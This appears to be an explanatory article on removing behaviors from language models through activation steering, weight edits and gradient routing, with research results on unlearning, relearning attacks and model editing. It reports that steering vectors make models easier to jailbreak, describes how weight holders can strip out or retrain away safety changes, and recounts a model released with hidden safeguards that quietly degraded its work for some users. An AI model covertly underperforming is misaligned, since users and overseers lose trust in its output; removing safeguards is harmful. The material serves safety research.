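# Removing a behavior from a language model: intervening on activations, weights or gradients

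## What removing a behavior means, and the three places to do it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, from which it also picks up abilities and habits they didn't intend. For example, it may answer questions about modifying viruses or agree with whatever a user claims. Removing a behavior means changing the model so that it loses that behavior but keeps its others. Developers can alter the numbers the model computes while it runs (activations), the numbers stored in its file (weights), or the corrections that training makes to those stored numbers (gradients).

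### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers. The software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that follow. A token embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Finally, an unembedding turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

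The layers communicate through a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so that after n layers the stream is a plain sum:

x_n = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n

Here x_0 is the embedding and each f is the output of one layer. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A change in one place can therefore affect every layer after it.

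The weights are the entries of the matrices in these layers and are the same for every input. The activations, including the residual stream, depend on the input and last for only one run of the model. Changing an activation therefore affects only that run, while changing a weight affects all later runs.

Training sets the weights. The training program gives the model a passage, looks at the probability p that the model assigned to the token that really came next, and computes a loss L = −log p, which is large when the model was badly wrong. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program then moves every weight w a small step the other way:

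w ← w − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this step over a very large number of tokens, and fine-tuning then repeats it on a smaller, chosen set of data.

### Three interventions on one layer

A single layer that multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W is enough to show where each intervention acts:

h = Wx

Intervening on activations changes h every time the model runs but leaves W unchanged. Steering replaces h with h + mv, where the steering vector v is a direction associated with the behavior and the strength m can be negative. Projection removes the part of h that lies along v. If v has length one, h becomes h − (v·h)v.

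A weight edit replaces W with W + ΔW once, and the developer saves the new weights. Every later input x produces Wx + ΔWx without extra software.

Gradient control acts earlier, on the updates that produce W. The developer multiplies each update by a mask M of zeros and ones, so the training step becomes W ← W − η(M ∘ ∇L). Using different masks for different kinds of data is called gradient routing. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let text on an unwanted subject update only a small reserved group of weights, then ablated that group (set it to zero) after training.

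The three approaches overlap. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write steering and weight fine-tuning as changes to one formula, h = Wx + b, where b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a fixed steering vector is the same as changing b, so a developer could store the change permanently in the model file. A general weight change has an effect, ΔWx, that varies with the input, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same mv whatever the input. A weight change also has many more numbers to adjust. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ΔW has about 16.8 million numbers and the steering vector has 4,096. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a related equivalence between small weight updates and shifts in activations, which may not hold when the changes are large.

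Changing where you intervene doesn't remove the trade-off between effect and damage either. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, full weight changes and LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that builds ΔW from two thin matrices) on models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. All three methods produced similarly shaped curves, in which stronger control pushed the model further toward the chosen trait but made coherent, on-topic answers less likely.

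The practical differences are larger. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists quick, cheap deployment and rollback as an advantage of methods without gradient training, including steering. A developer who has masked gradients during a pretraining run cannot deploy or undo the change quickly and cheaply.

### Where the target lies and what persists

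The labels "activation", "weight" and "gradient" conflate the quantity in which the developer defines the target with what persists after the work is done. For example, Li, Pan and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Unlearning is the further training of a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as pushing the model's activations on unwanted text toward a random direction while holding its activations on other text near their old values. RMU defines its target in activations, reaches it through gradient steps, and leaves the result in the weights, so "activation method" and "weight method" each describe only part of it.

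| Method | Where the developer defines the target | How the change comes about | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or projection at run time | Activations | Extra arithmetic in every run | Nothing in the model file |
| Weight edit | Weights, or the output they should give | One direct computation | Changed weights |
| RMU | Activations | Further training | Changed weights |
| Gradient routing | The weights that each kind of data may update | Masked training steps, then ablation | Weights with the reserved part at zero |
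| Preventative steering | Activations | Fine-tuning with a steering vector for the unwanted trait switched on | Changed weights, without the vector |

### Capability and propensity

"Behavior" covers both what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). A locksmith has the capability to open the neighbor's front door but not the propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes the opposite case, a system that is able to assign staff to tasks well but does it badly because it favors one gender or age group.

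They also put the difference into mathematics. For a capability of level θ and a task of difficulty b, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More capability never hurts. For a propensity, success requires θ to lie between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the probability is proportional to

σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

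which has the shape of a hill. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser misses it and so does a timid one.

A developer can reduce a model's knowledge of bioweapons as far as possible, but has to stop partway when reducing flattery, because a model pushed too far will contradict users who are right. It is also harder to tell how far to reduce flattery, and tests for measuring such traits are still at an early stage. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test questions for 28 propensities, each question written for a particular range of the trait. When a language model rated the questions without seeing the intended range, it recovered that range exactly for 30.5% of them and came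 within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

Capabilities and propensities may also call for different methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept hazardous biology out of their models by filtering the relevant documents out of the training data. Other groups had filtered out toxic text and ended up with models that were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch, while a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without those documents.

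### Suppression and removal

A model that no longer shows a capability may still store it in its weights. Such a capability is suppressed, and it can be restored with little effort, much as an adult who cycled to school as a child but no longer rides could show within ten minutes that they know how. If the capability has been removed, the model is like an adult who never learned to ride, and restoring the capability takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch.

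Changing a model's weights does not necessarily remove a behavior. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by what they are meant to achieve. They class RMU as suppression, even though it changes the weights permanently.

Comparing outputs is too weak a test of removal, though much of the literature defines success that way. Ren and colleagues' ideal is a model whose output probabilities match those of a model retrained without the forget set, the data representing what should be lost. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from behavioral suppression, through weakened internal representations, to "true forgetting", which it also defines by equivalent behavior. But when Lee and colleagues trained a model until its outputs matched those of one that had never seen the unwanted data, it still relearned the lost skill much faster. In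 an experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret hidden by a weight edit came back after a single training step on the secret itself. A relearning attack, which fine-tunes a treated model to bring the capability back, is a better test because it measures what the weights still hold.

### Who might undo the change

Whether suppression is good enough depends on who will try to reverse it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that only choose the model's input from attacks that tamper with its activations or weights. In practice there are three kinds of adversary: people who can only choose the model's input, people who can fine-tune the model without possessing it, and people who possess it.

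A user who can only write prompts cannot remove steering or undo the effects of weight edits and gradient control. The user can still search for a wording that gets around the suppression, or supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider runs the gradient steps. This gives the customer indirect access to the weights, which is enough for a relearning attack but not for switching anything off. The provider can keep steering the customized model at run time, although a vector computed on the old weights may fit the new ones less well. As another remedy, Li and colleagues suggest running unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model is deployed.

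Run-time steering offers no protection against someone who holds the weights, whether they downloaded an open model or stole a closed one. The steering vector belongs to the software around the model, so the holder can leave it out. Weight edits and unlearning stay in the file, but the holder can train against them for as long as money and data last, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own unlearning method does not prevent relearning in open models. With gradient routing, if the developer ablates the reserved weights before release, the holder can't restore the capability by disabling a component and has to teach it to the model again. The developer can't fix a mistake later, because nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

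### The yardsticks

Researchers usually measure the effect on hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Li and colleagues asked about precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so that the test could not be used as a manual. They take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge for serious misuse. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help with such misuse, since it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

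Low scores can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. A model that scores 40% may therefore know very little biology, and part of any fall toward 25% may come from losing a test-taking trick rather than knowledge. The researchers made a stricter set of 868 questions by discarding those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

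For retained skills the common test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Some of those subjects are biological, so a drop may be partly intended, and O'Brien and colleagues report the 53 other subjects separately. MMLU also says little about whether a model can still write. Che and colleagues therefore combine it with AGIEval, a second exam, and with MT-Bench, which grades longer answers and which they give half the weight. Their unlearning score sets the loss of the target against the loss of this combined utility:

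score = [(WMDP before − WMDP after) − (utility before − utility after)] / (WMDP before − chance)

An unlearning score of 1 means chance performance on the target and no damage elsewhere. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, RMU reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility from about 0.65 to 0.59, for a score of (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45, or 0.84. Gradient Difference raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set (the data that represent what should stay). It reduced WMDP accuracy slightly further, to 0.25, but scored only 0.17 because its MT-Bench result fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

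Held-out loss measures the effect of an intervention more finely than any exam. It is the ordinary training loss, computed on text the model did not train on, once for the unwanted subject and once for everything else. A successful intervention raises the loss on the unwanted subject and leaves the loss on everything else unchanged. Shilov and colleagues also use held-out loss to measure how much extra compute their method needs, and found that training took 6% more compute to reach the same loss on general knowledge.

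None of these measures distinguishes suppression from removal. To do that, researchers measure how much training on the unwanted subject restores the capability, and compare it with the amount needed by an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia, where biology was the unwanted subject, a model treated with RMU returned to the baseline's loss on biology after 13 million tokens of biology text. Models trained on filtered data, which serve as approximate oracles, needed 85 to 92 million, and the gradient-routed model needed 92 million. The RMU model needed only about one-seventh as much retraining as these models, which suggests that RMU had mostly suppressed the capability rather than removed it.

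Fine-tuning is better measured in tokens than in training steps. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost, and that good data is more likely to be the bottleneck. For example, the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

The treated model's relearning speed has to be compared with an oracle's, because comparison with a blank model would make almost any intervention look like a failure. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models that received no training signal for replies to check. When they restored that signal, the models reached the required level with under 1% of the tokens that an untrained model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5% with the warm-up steps included. The models learned the skill quickly because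 of everything else they had learned about chess, though they had never been taught it directly, and they needed fewer tokens as they improved. Fast relearning therefore doesn't prove that a capability was hidden in the weights. The oracle has to match the treated model in size and general ability, or the difference in relearning speed will partly reflect how good the two models are at everything else.

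## Steering activations while the model runs

Steering acts only on a model's activations, so it can suppress a behavior but not remove it. The developer looks for a direction in activation space associated with the unwanted behavior, then reduces the activations along that direction whenever the model generates text. This requires a few hundred example prompts and usually doesn't involve training the model.

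### Finding a direction

The usual method compares two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior and, ideally, in nothing else. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, applied it to abstention, which means declining a question for lack of a reliable answer. They ran three models on answerable and unanswerable questions, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

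r = (average h with the behavior) − (average h without it)

Dividing r by its length gives d, a vector of length one called a difference-of-means direction. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the average activation is (1.7, 1.6) with the behavior and (0.5, 0) without it, then r = (1.2, 1.6), its length is 2, and d = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product d·h measures how far an activation h extends along d. It is 2.3 for the average with the behavior and 0.3 for the average without it.

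The difference also captures anything else that separates the two sets. Lim and colleagues computed one direction from each of three datasets and steered a model with each in turn on the same question, about what a computer network installed in 1999. The question came with a passage that contained the answer. With the direction from a reading test, the model replied that the text had no information on the matter. With the direction from unsolvable mathematics problems, it replied that the question was too vague, and with the one from questions with false premises, it mentioned a trick question. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to extract the component that the three directions share, and steered with that.

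Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers label these directions, called features, according to the texts in which they are active. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of computing power but doesn't require contrasting prompts. The model's own neurons also provide directions, without the need to train an autoencoder. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that these vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

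### Choosing the layer and the strength

The developer also has to choose where to add the vector and how strongly. Lim and colleagues tested a range of layers and strengths on a separate set of prompts, discarded every setting that produced broken text more than 10% of the time, and kept the layer with the largest effect. They then chose the smallest strength that reached 95% of the maximum effect at that layer. They added the vector at every token, although they had measured it only at the last token of the prompt.

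Activations differ in size between models and layers, so the researchers expressed the strength as a multiple of the typical activation length. They chose 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.05 for Gemma-3-12B, so a strength that suits one model can be far too much for another. With these settings, steering toward abstention made the models decline 78 to 100% of the answerable questions they had attempted before, and 88 to 93% of questions from a dataset not used to find the direction. Steering the other way strongly reduced abstention.

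A vector can also do different things at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model for four tasks at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but steer for an unrelated third task when added together. He made these vectors as counterexamples, and an ordinary difference-of-means vector may be more predictable. Still, a developer can't assume that half the strength has half the effect, or that two vectors that work separately will work together.

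### Subtraction and projection

Once d is known, the developer can either subtract a fixed amount of it from the activation h, giving h − αd for a strength α, or project d out of h, giving h − d(d·h). In the example, a natural choice for α is 2, the distance between the two averages. The table applies both operations to three activations.

| Activation h | Component along d (d·h) | After projection | After subtracting 2d |
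|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) | (−1.2, −0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.4, −2.2) |

The activation (2, 1) carries the behavior strongly. Projection and subtraction give the same result here because the activation's component along d equals α. The activation (0, 1) barely carries the behavior. Projection removes its component of 0.8, while subtraction removes 2 and leaves −1.2, which is further from zero than 0.8. The activation (0.8, −0.6) has no component along d, so projection leaves it unchanged, but subtraction still shifts it by 2, as it does the other two.

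The main drawback of subtracting a fixed offset is that it changes the activations by the same amount on every prompt. If one prompt in a thousand triggers the behavior, the subtraction disturbs the other 999 for no benefit, and the later layers have to work with activations unlike those in training.

Projection changes such inputs less, but it sets their component along d to zero, which may not be the normal value. Harmless prompts in the example average 0.3 along d, so projection pushes a typical one slightly below its usual level. The developer could instead move the component to that average by replacing h with h + (0.3 − d·h)d, which turns (0, 1) into (−0.3, 0.6). Unlike subtraction, projection can't push a model toward the opposite behavior, but a developer can store a projection permanently in the weights.

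### Steering only when the behavior is present

A gate reduces the disturbance by checking for the behavior before steering. The update becomes h − α g(h) d, where g(h) lies between 0 and 1. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) sets g(h) to either 0 or 1, depending on how closely the activation aligns with a direction for the triggering condition. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) also allows values in between, based on the output of a small trained classifier. In the example, a gate that is 1 when d·h exceeds 1.3, halfway between the two averages, and 0 otherwise would steer (2, 1) and leave the other two activations unchanged.

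Once open, such a gate lets the whole vector through, including entries that have nothing to do with the behavior. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a separability gate, computed once in advance, which keeps only the entries that distinguish examples with the behavior from examples without it. For each entry, the method estimates the probability that a random example with the behavior has a higher value than a random example without it. A probability of one half means the entry carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps entries with a probability below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

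A posterior gate then decides again at every token. It models each entry's values as two bell curves, one for text with the behavior and one for text without, and steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the first curve. If the curves in the example have equal width, the gate opens above 1.1 for the first entry and above 0.8 for the second, again halfway between the averages. For (2, 1) it opens on both entries, and subtracting r gives (0.8, −0.6) as before. For (0, 1) it opens only on the second, which gives (0, −0.6). This disturbs the vector less than subtracting all of r, which gives (−1.2, −0.6), but a gate on the whole vector would have left it unchanged, so it makes sense to combine the two kinds of gate, as Fereidouni and colleagues do.

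They tested the combination on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. For each method, they took the largest reduction in toxicity that raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered the probability of the correct answer on MMLU by at most 3%. Gemma-3 4B produced toxic text in 6.52% of continuations without steering, 3.52% with DSAS alone and 0.48% with DSAS and both new gates. In Qwen-3 1.7B, the rate fell from 6.42% without steering to 4.06% with DSAS alone and 2.32% with DSAS and both gates.

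Steering away from a topic, such as football or babies, worked less well. With both gates on, the models still mentioned the topic at 49 to 61% of the original rate, depending on the model and on whether the researchers used CAST or DSAS. The posterior gate also gives the behavior a 50% starting probability, so it steers too often in a service where nearly all requests are harmless. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a lower starting probability for such cases but haven't tested it systematically.

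### Side effects on other behavior

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on MMLU and a medical test held steady between −5 and 5 for all 29 features, and fell sharply outside that range.

Even within this range, some features had unexpected effects. Moving a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the answers on immigration more (by 21.6%) than the feature for immigration (3.9%). But features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories of the test. A feature's label describes the texts in which it is active, not necessarily the effect of turning it up.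 The measurements were also noisy, with ten sampled answers per question.

General exams sometimes miss the damage that matters most. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, studied overrefusal, a model's habit of rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and included examples of proper refusals when computing the vectors to protect that behavior. They then tested unrelated skills, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

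Difference-of-means steering raised the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.2-3B answered from 68% to 100%. MMLU scores mostly changed by a few points, although one method lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 29 points. The models mostly continued to refuse plainly harmful requests, but every method made all four models less safe against jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's safety score dropped from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. The researchers found that jailbreaks make the activations of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests will then also make it more likely to answer jailbroken ones.

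Some spillover from overrefusal to refusal is unsurprising because the two are closely related, but vectors with less obvious connections to refusal also weaken it. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) used harmless data to make one vector for greater compliance and another for answers in JSON, a structured data format. The compliance vector reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%, but raised its harmful responses to harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and its harmful responses from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated jailbreak attack, the same model's rate of harmful responses rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector.

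Even steering in a random direction can make a model comply with harmful requests. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this on several families of open models in *The Rogue Scalpel*, the compliance rate rose from 0% to between 2 and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The 2026 conference version gives a lower range, 1 to 13%. Most of the random vectors were at least as long as a typical activation, so steering with shorter vectors may do less harm.

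Other groups have found the same problem with meaningful directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward self-awareness raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. With simple attacks added, the rate was 80%. When Lim and colleagues steered their three models away from abstention, the models stopped refusing 72 to 100% of harmful requests. That experiment is especially relevant to removing a behavior because a developer might well want a model to say "I don't know" less often.

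Researchers disagree about how easy this is to repair. Lim and colleagues removed the part of their abstention vector that lay along the direction for safety refusal, which weakened the side effect in two of three models but did not eliminate it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports better results from using optimization to find the harmful component, while limiting how much of the intended effect could be lost and how many harmless requests the model could refuse. Removing that component restored most of the lost safety, including against types of attack not used in the search. The two results are compatible if the part of a vector that weakens refusal isn't the part that lies along the usual refusal direction. In that case, checking a vector's overlap with known safety directions would not be enough, and developers would have to test the steered model itself.

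### Variation across inputs and settings

The intended effect of steering can also vary with the source of the prompts. Goyal and Daumé tested five methods. With one of them, Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 percentage points more of the harmless requests in a test set that resembled the training examples, but 21 points fewer in a different set. The other four methods improved results on both sets. A developer therefore needs to test a vector on prompts from a different source to tell whether it captures the behavior or only the style of the examples.

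The best steering strength can also depend on the setting. Developers usually tune it in short chats, but the same model may later work as an agent that calls tools and reads their output. The best strength can then be higher or lower, depending on the model. Comparing the two settings at a single strength doesn't reveal this shift. Suppose steering works best at strength 4 in chat and at strength 6 in the agent, and gets weaker on either side. It will look less effective in the agent than in chat at strength 3, and more effective at strength 7, even if it works equally well in both at their best strengths. Developers who move a steered model from chat to an agent therefore need to measure the effect over a range of strengths again.

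### Resistance in larger models

Some models partly recover from steering while it is being applied. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability with a list of body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

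Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and did better on the last attempt in 3.8%. In the four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, successful restarts stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were none in 7,892 answers. The effect was strongest at medium strengths, because weak steering gave the model nothing to correct and strong steering produced gibberish. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without comment. They also can't say whether size, design or training explains the difference between the models.

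Much of the correction seems to be a response to the text already written. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected course in 7 to 13.5% of cases. But the text alone did not fully explain why the steered model then stayed on the subject. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while adding an instruction to stop and return to the subject raised them to 14.8%. Such resistance could protect a model against someone tampering with its activations, but it could also undo a developer's own steering.

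The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering may fail on stronger models. At low strengths a model recovers from the steering, and at high strengths its output becomes incoherent, so steering is useful only in between. If models get better at recovering, this useful range will shrink and may eventually disappear. The essay expresses particular concern about safety tests in which developers steer a model away from recognizing that it is being tested.

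To check the idea, the author took the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in one sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon, and used it to try to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes call the bird an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer over a range of steering strengths, while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that produced the wrong answer also narrowed as model size increased.

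This is weak evidence for a general limit. The vector came from a single pair of words, and readers of the essay suggested steering more layers and using better vectors. A well-known fact may also be harder to override than a habit or a vague belief, because the author suspects that larger models store such facts more redundantly. Lim and colleagues successfully steered Gemma-3-12B, with a different target and a direction computed from many examples. Even in Llama-3.3-70B, where the steering pulled answers toward an obviously irrelevant topic, more than 96% of steered answers showed no successful restart. A vector against flattery may meet less resistance, since less flattery would leave fewer odd passages in the text to correct.

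The author concedes that better methods may work, but argues that developers would have to keep finding new ones as models improve. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who plans to rely on steering for safety. But the experiments support only the narrower claim that simple vectors are harder to tune on some larger models, and none of them involved a model near the current frontier.

### Use in models served to the public

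There is little public evidence of developers steering the models they serve. The clearest case, Golden Gate Claude, was a demonstration that nobody relied on for safety. Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet so much that the model kept mentioning the bridge, and briefly opened this version to the public in May 2024.

According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden safeguards that reduced its abilities for users working on frontier language models, for example on training pipelines or chip designs. Critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologized within days. The episode doesn't establish that Anthropic steered the model's activations, because hidden instructions or a switch to a weaker model could also have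 produced this effect.

The episode does point to a practical problem with steering a product. Users can't tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can do, and developers can miss the vector's effects too if they tested the model only before adding it. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests, including automated attacks, whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes.

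## Editing the stored weights directly

Unlike a steering vector, a weight edit becomes part of the model file.

### Storing a projection in the weights

A developer can move a projection into the weights without any approximation. If a layer computes h = Wx and d is a direction of length one, the projected output is

h − d(d·h) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx = W'x

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and ddᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ. Neither I − ddᵀ nor W depends on the input, so the developer can multiply them once and save the product W' in place of W.

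The direction in the earlier example was d = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the layer's weights, written row by row, are W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]]. Then

I − ddᵀ = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

W' = [[0.8, −0.48], [−0.6, 0.36]]

Editing the weights changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), and the output for the input (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.36). The new outputs are the same as those that projection gave at run time.

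Editing one layer is rarely enough, because other layers can still write along d. To match a projection applied throughout the model, the developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, along with any bias vectors. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) also uses weaker and opposite versions of the edit. Replacing W with W − a·ddᵀW, where a is between 0 and 1, removes only part of the component along d. With a = 0.5, the output (2, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.2), and its component along d falls from 2 to 1. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the behavior by enlarging the component along d, but only if the output already has one.

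A constant offset can't be stored in W', because multiplying zero by any matrix gives zero. It has to go into the layer's bias, and the developer must add one if the layer has none, as in the Llama models. Setting the component along d to its normal value of 0.3, instead of to zero, requires both W' and a bias of 0.3d. A gate that steers only when the behavior is present can't be stored this way, because its effect isn't linear in the input.

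The stored projection changes W by −d(dᵀW), which is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. In the example, the column is (0.6, 0.8) and the row is −(2, 0.8). The column sets the direction in which the output changes, and the row sets how strongly each input triggers the change. For a projection, the developer chooses only the output direction, but changing a single fact also requires choosing the input.

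### Rewriting single facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The method treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the activation inside the layer at the last token of a subject's name, such as "Space Needle". The layer then adds the value Wk to the residual stream, and this value may include the information that the tower is in Seattle.

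To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes k as an average over several texts that end in the name. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". This search uses gradient descent, but it adjusts only the vector v. The last step changes the weights:

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on common inputs. If C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and W is as above, the old value is (2, 1). Replacing it with (0, 1) gives W' = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The unrelated key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1), but the key (0.5, 1), which overlaps with k, now produces (0, 1.5) instead of (1, 1.5). The edit is therefore most likely to damage other facts whose keys resemble k.

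ROME's edits succeeded 99.8% of the time in a test of 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of such edits to identify which layers were edited, so people with access to the weights may be able to find an edit.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, computes

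ΔW = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the new keys, R holds the differences between the desired and current values, and C₀ represents the keys already in use. The formula is a compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, from the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, against 27.0% before. When the researchers instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, accuracy fell to 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

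Both methods replace an old answer with a new one, so the developer has to specify each fact in advance and decide what the model should output instead. This makes them better suited to correcting facts than to removing behaviors, since a hazardous skill may depend on thousands of facts that nobody has listed.

### Damage from repeated edits

Developers who patch a model every week can't put all their edits into one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the edits increasingly changed other facts. Newer methods postponed the problem. According to *HiEdit* (2026), most earlier methods' scores on general language tasks fell sharply after 5,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, while its own method still performed well after 20,000.

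Whether edits are made successively or in a single batch matters more than the number of facts edited. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a method that restricts each change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, both failed after about 2,000 successive edits, and the model lost both the new facts and its general language ability. Batch editing still worked with 10,000 facts.

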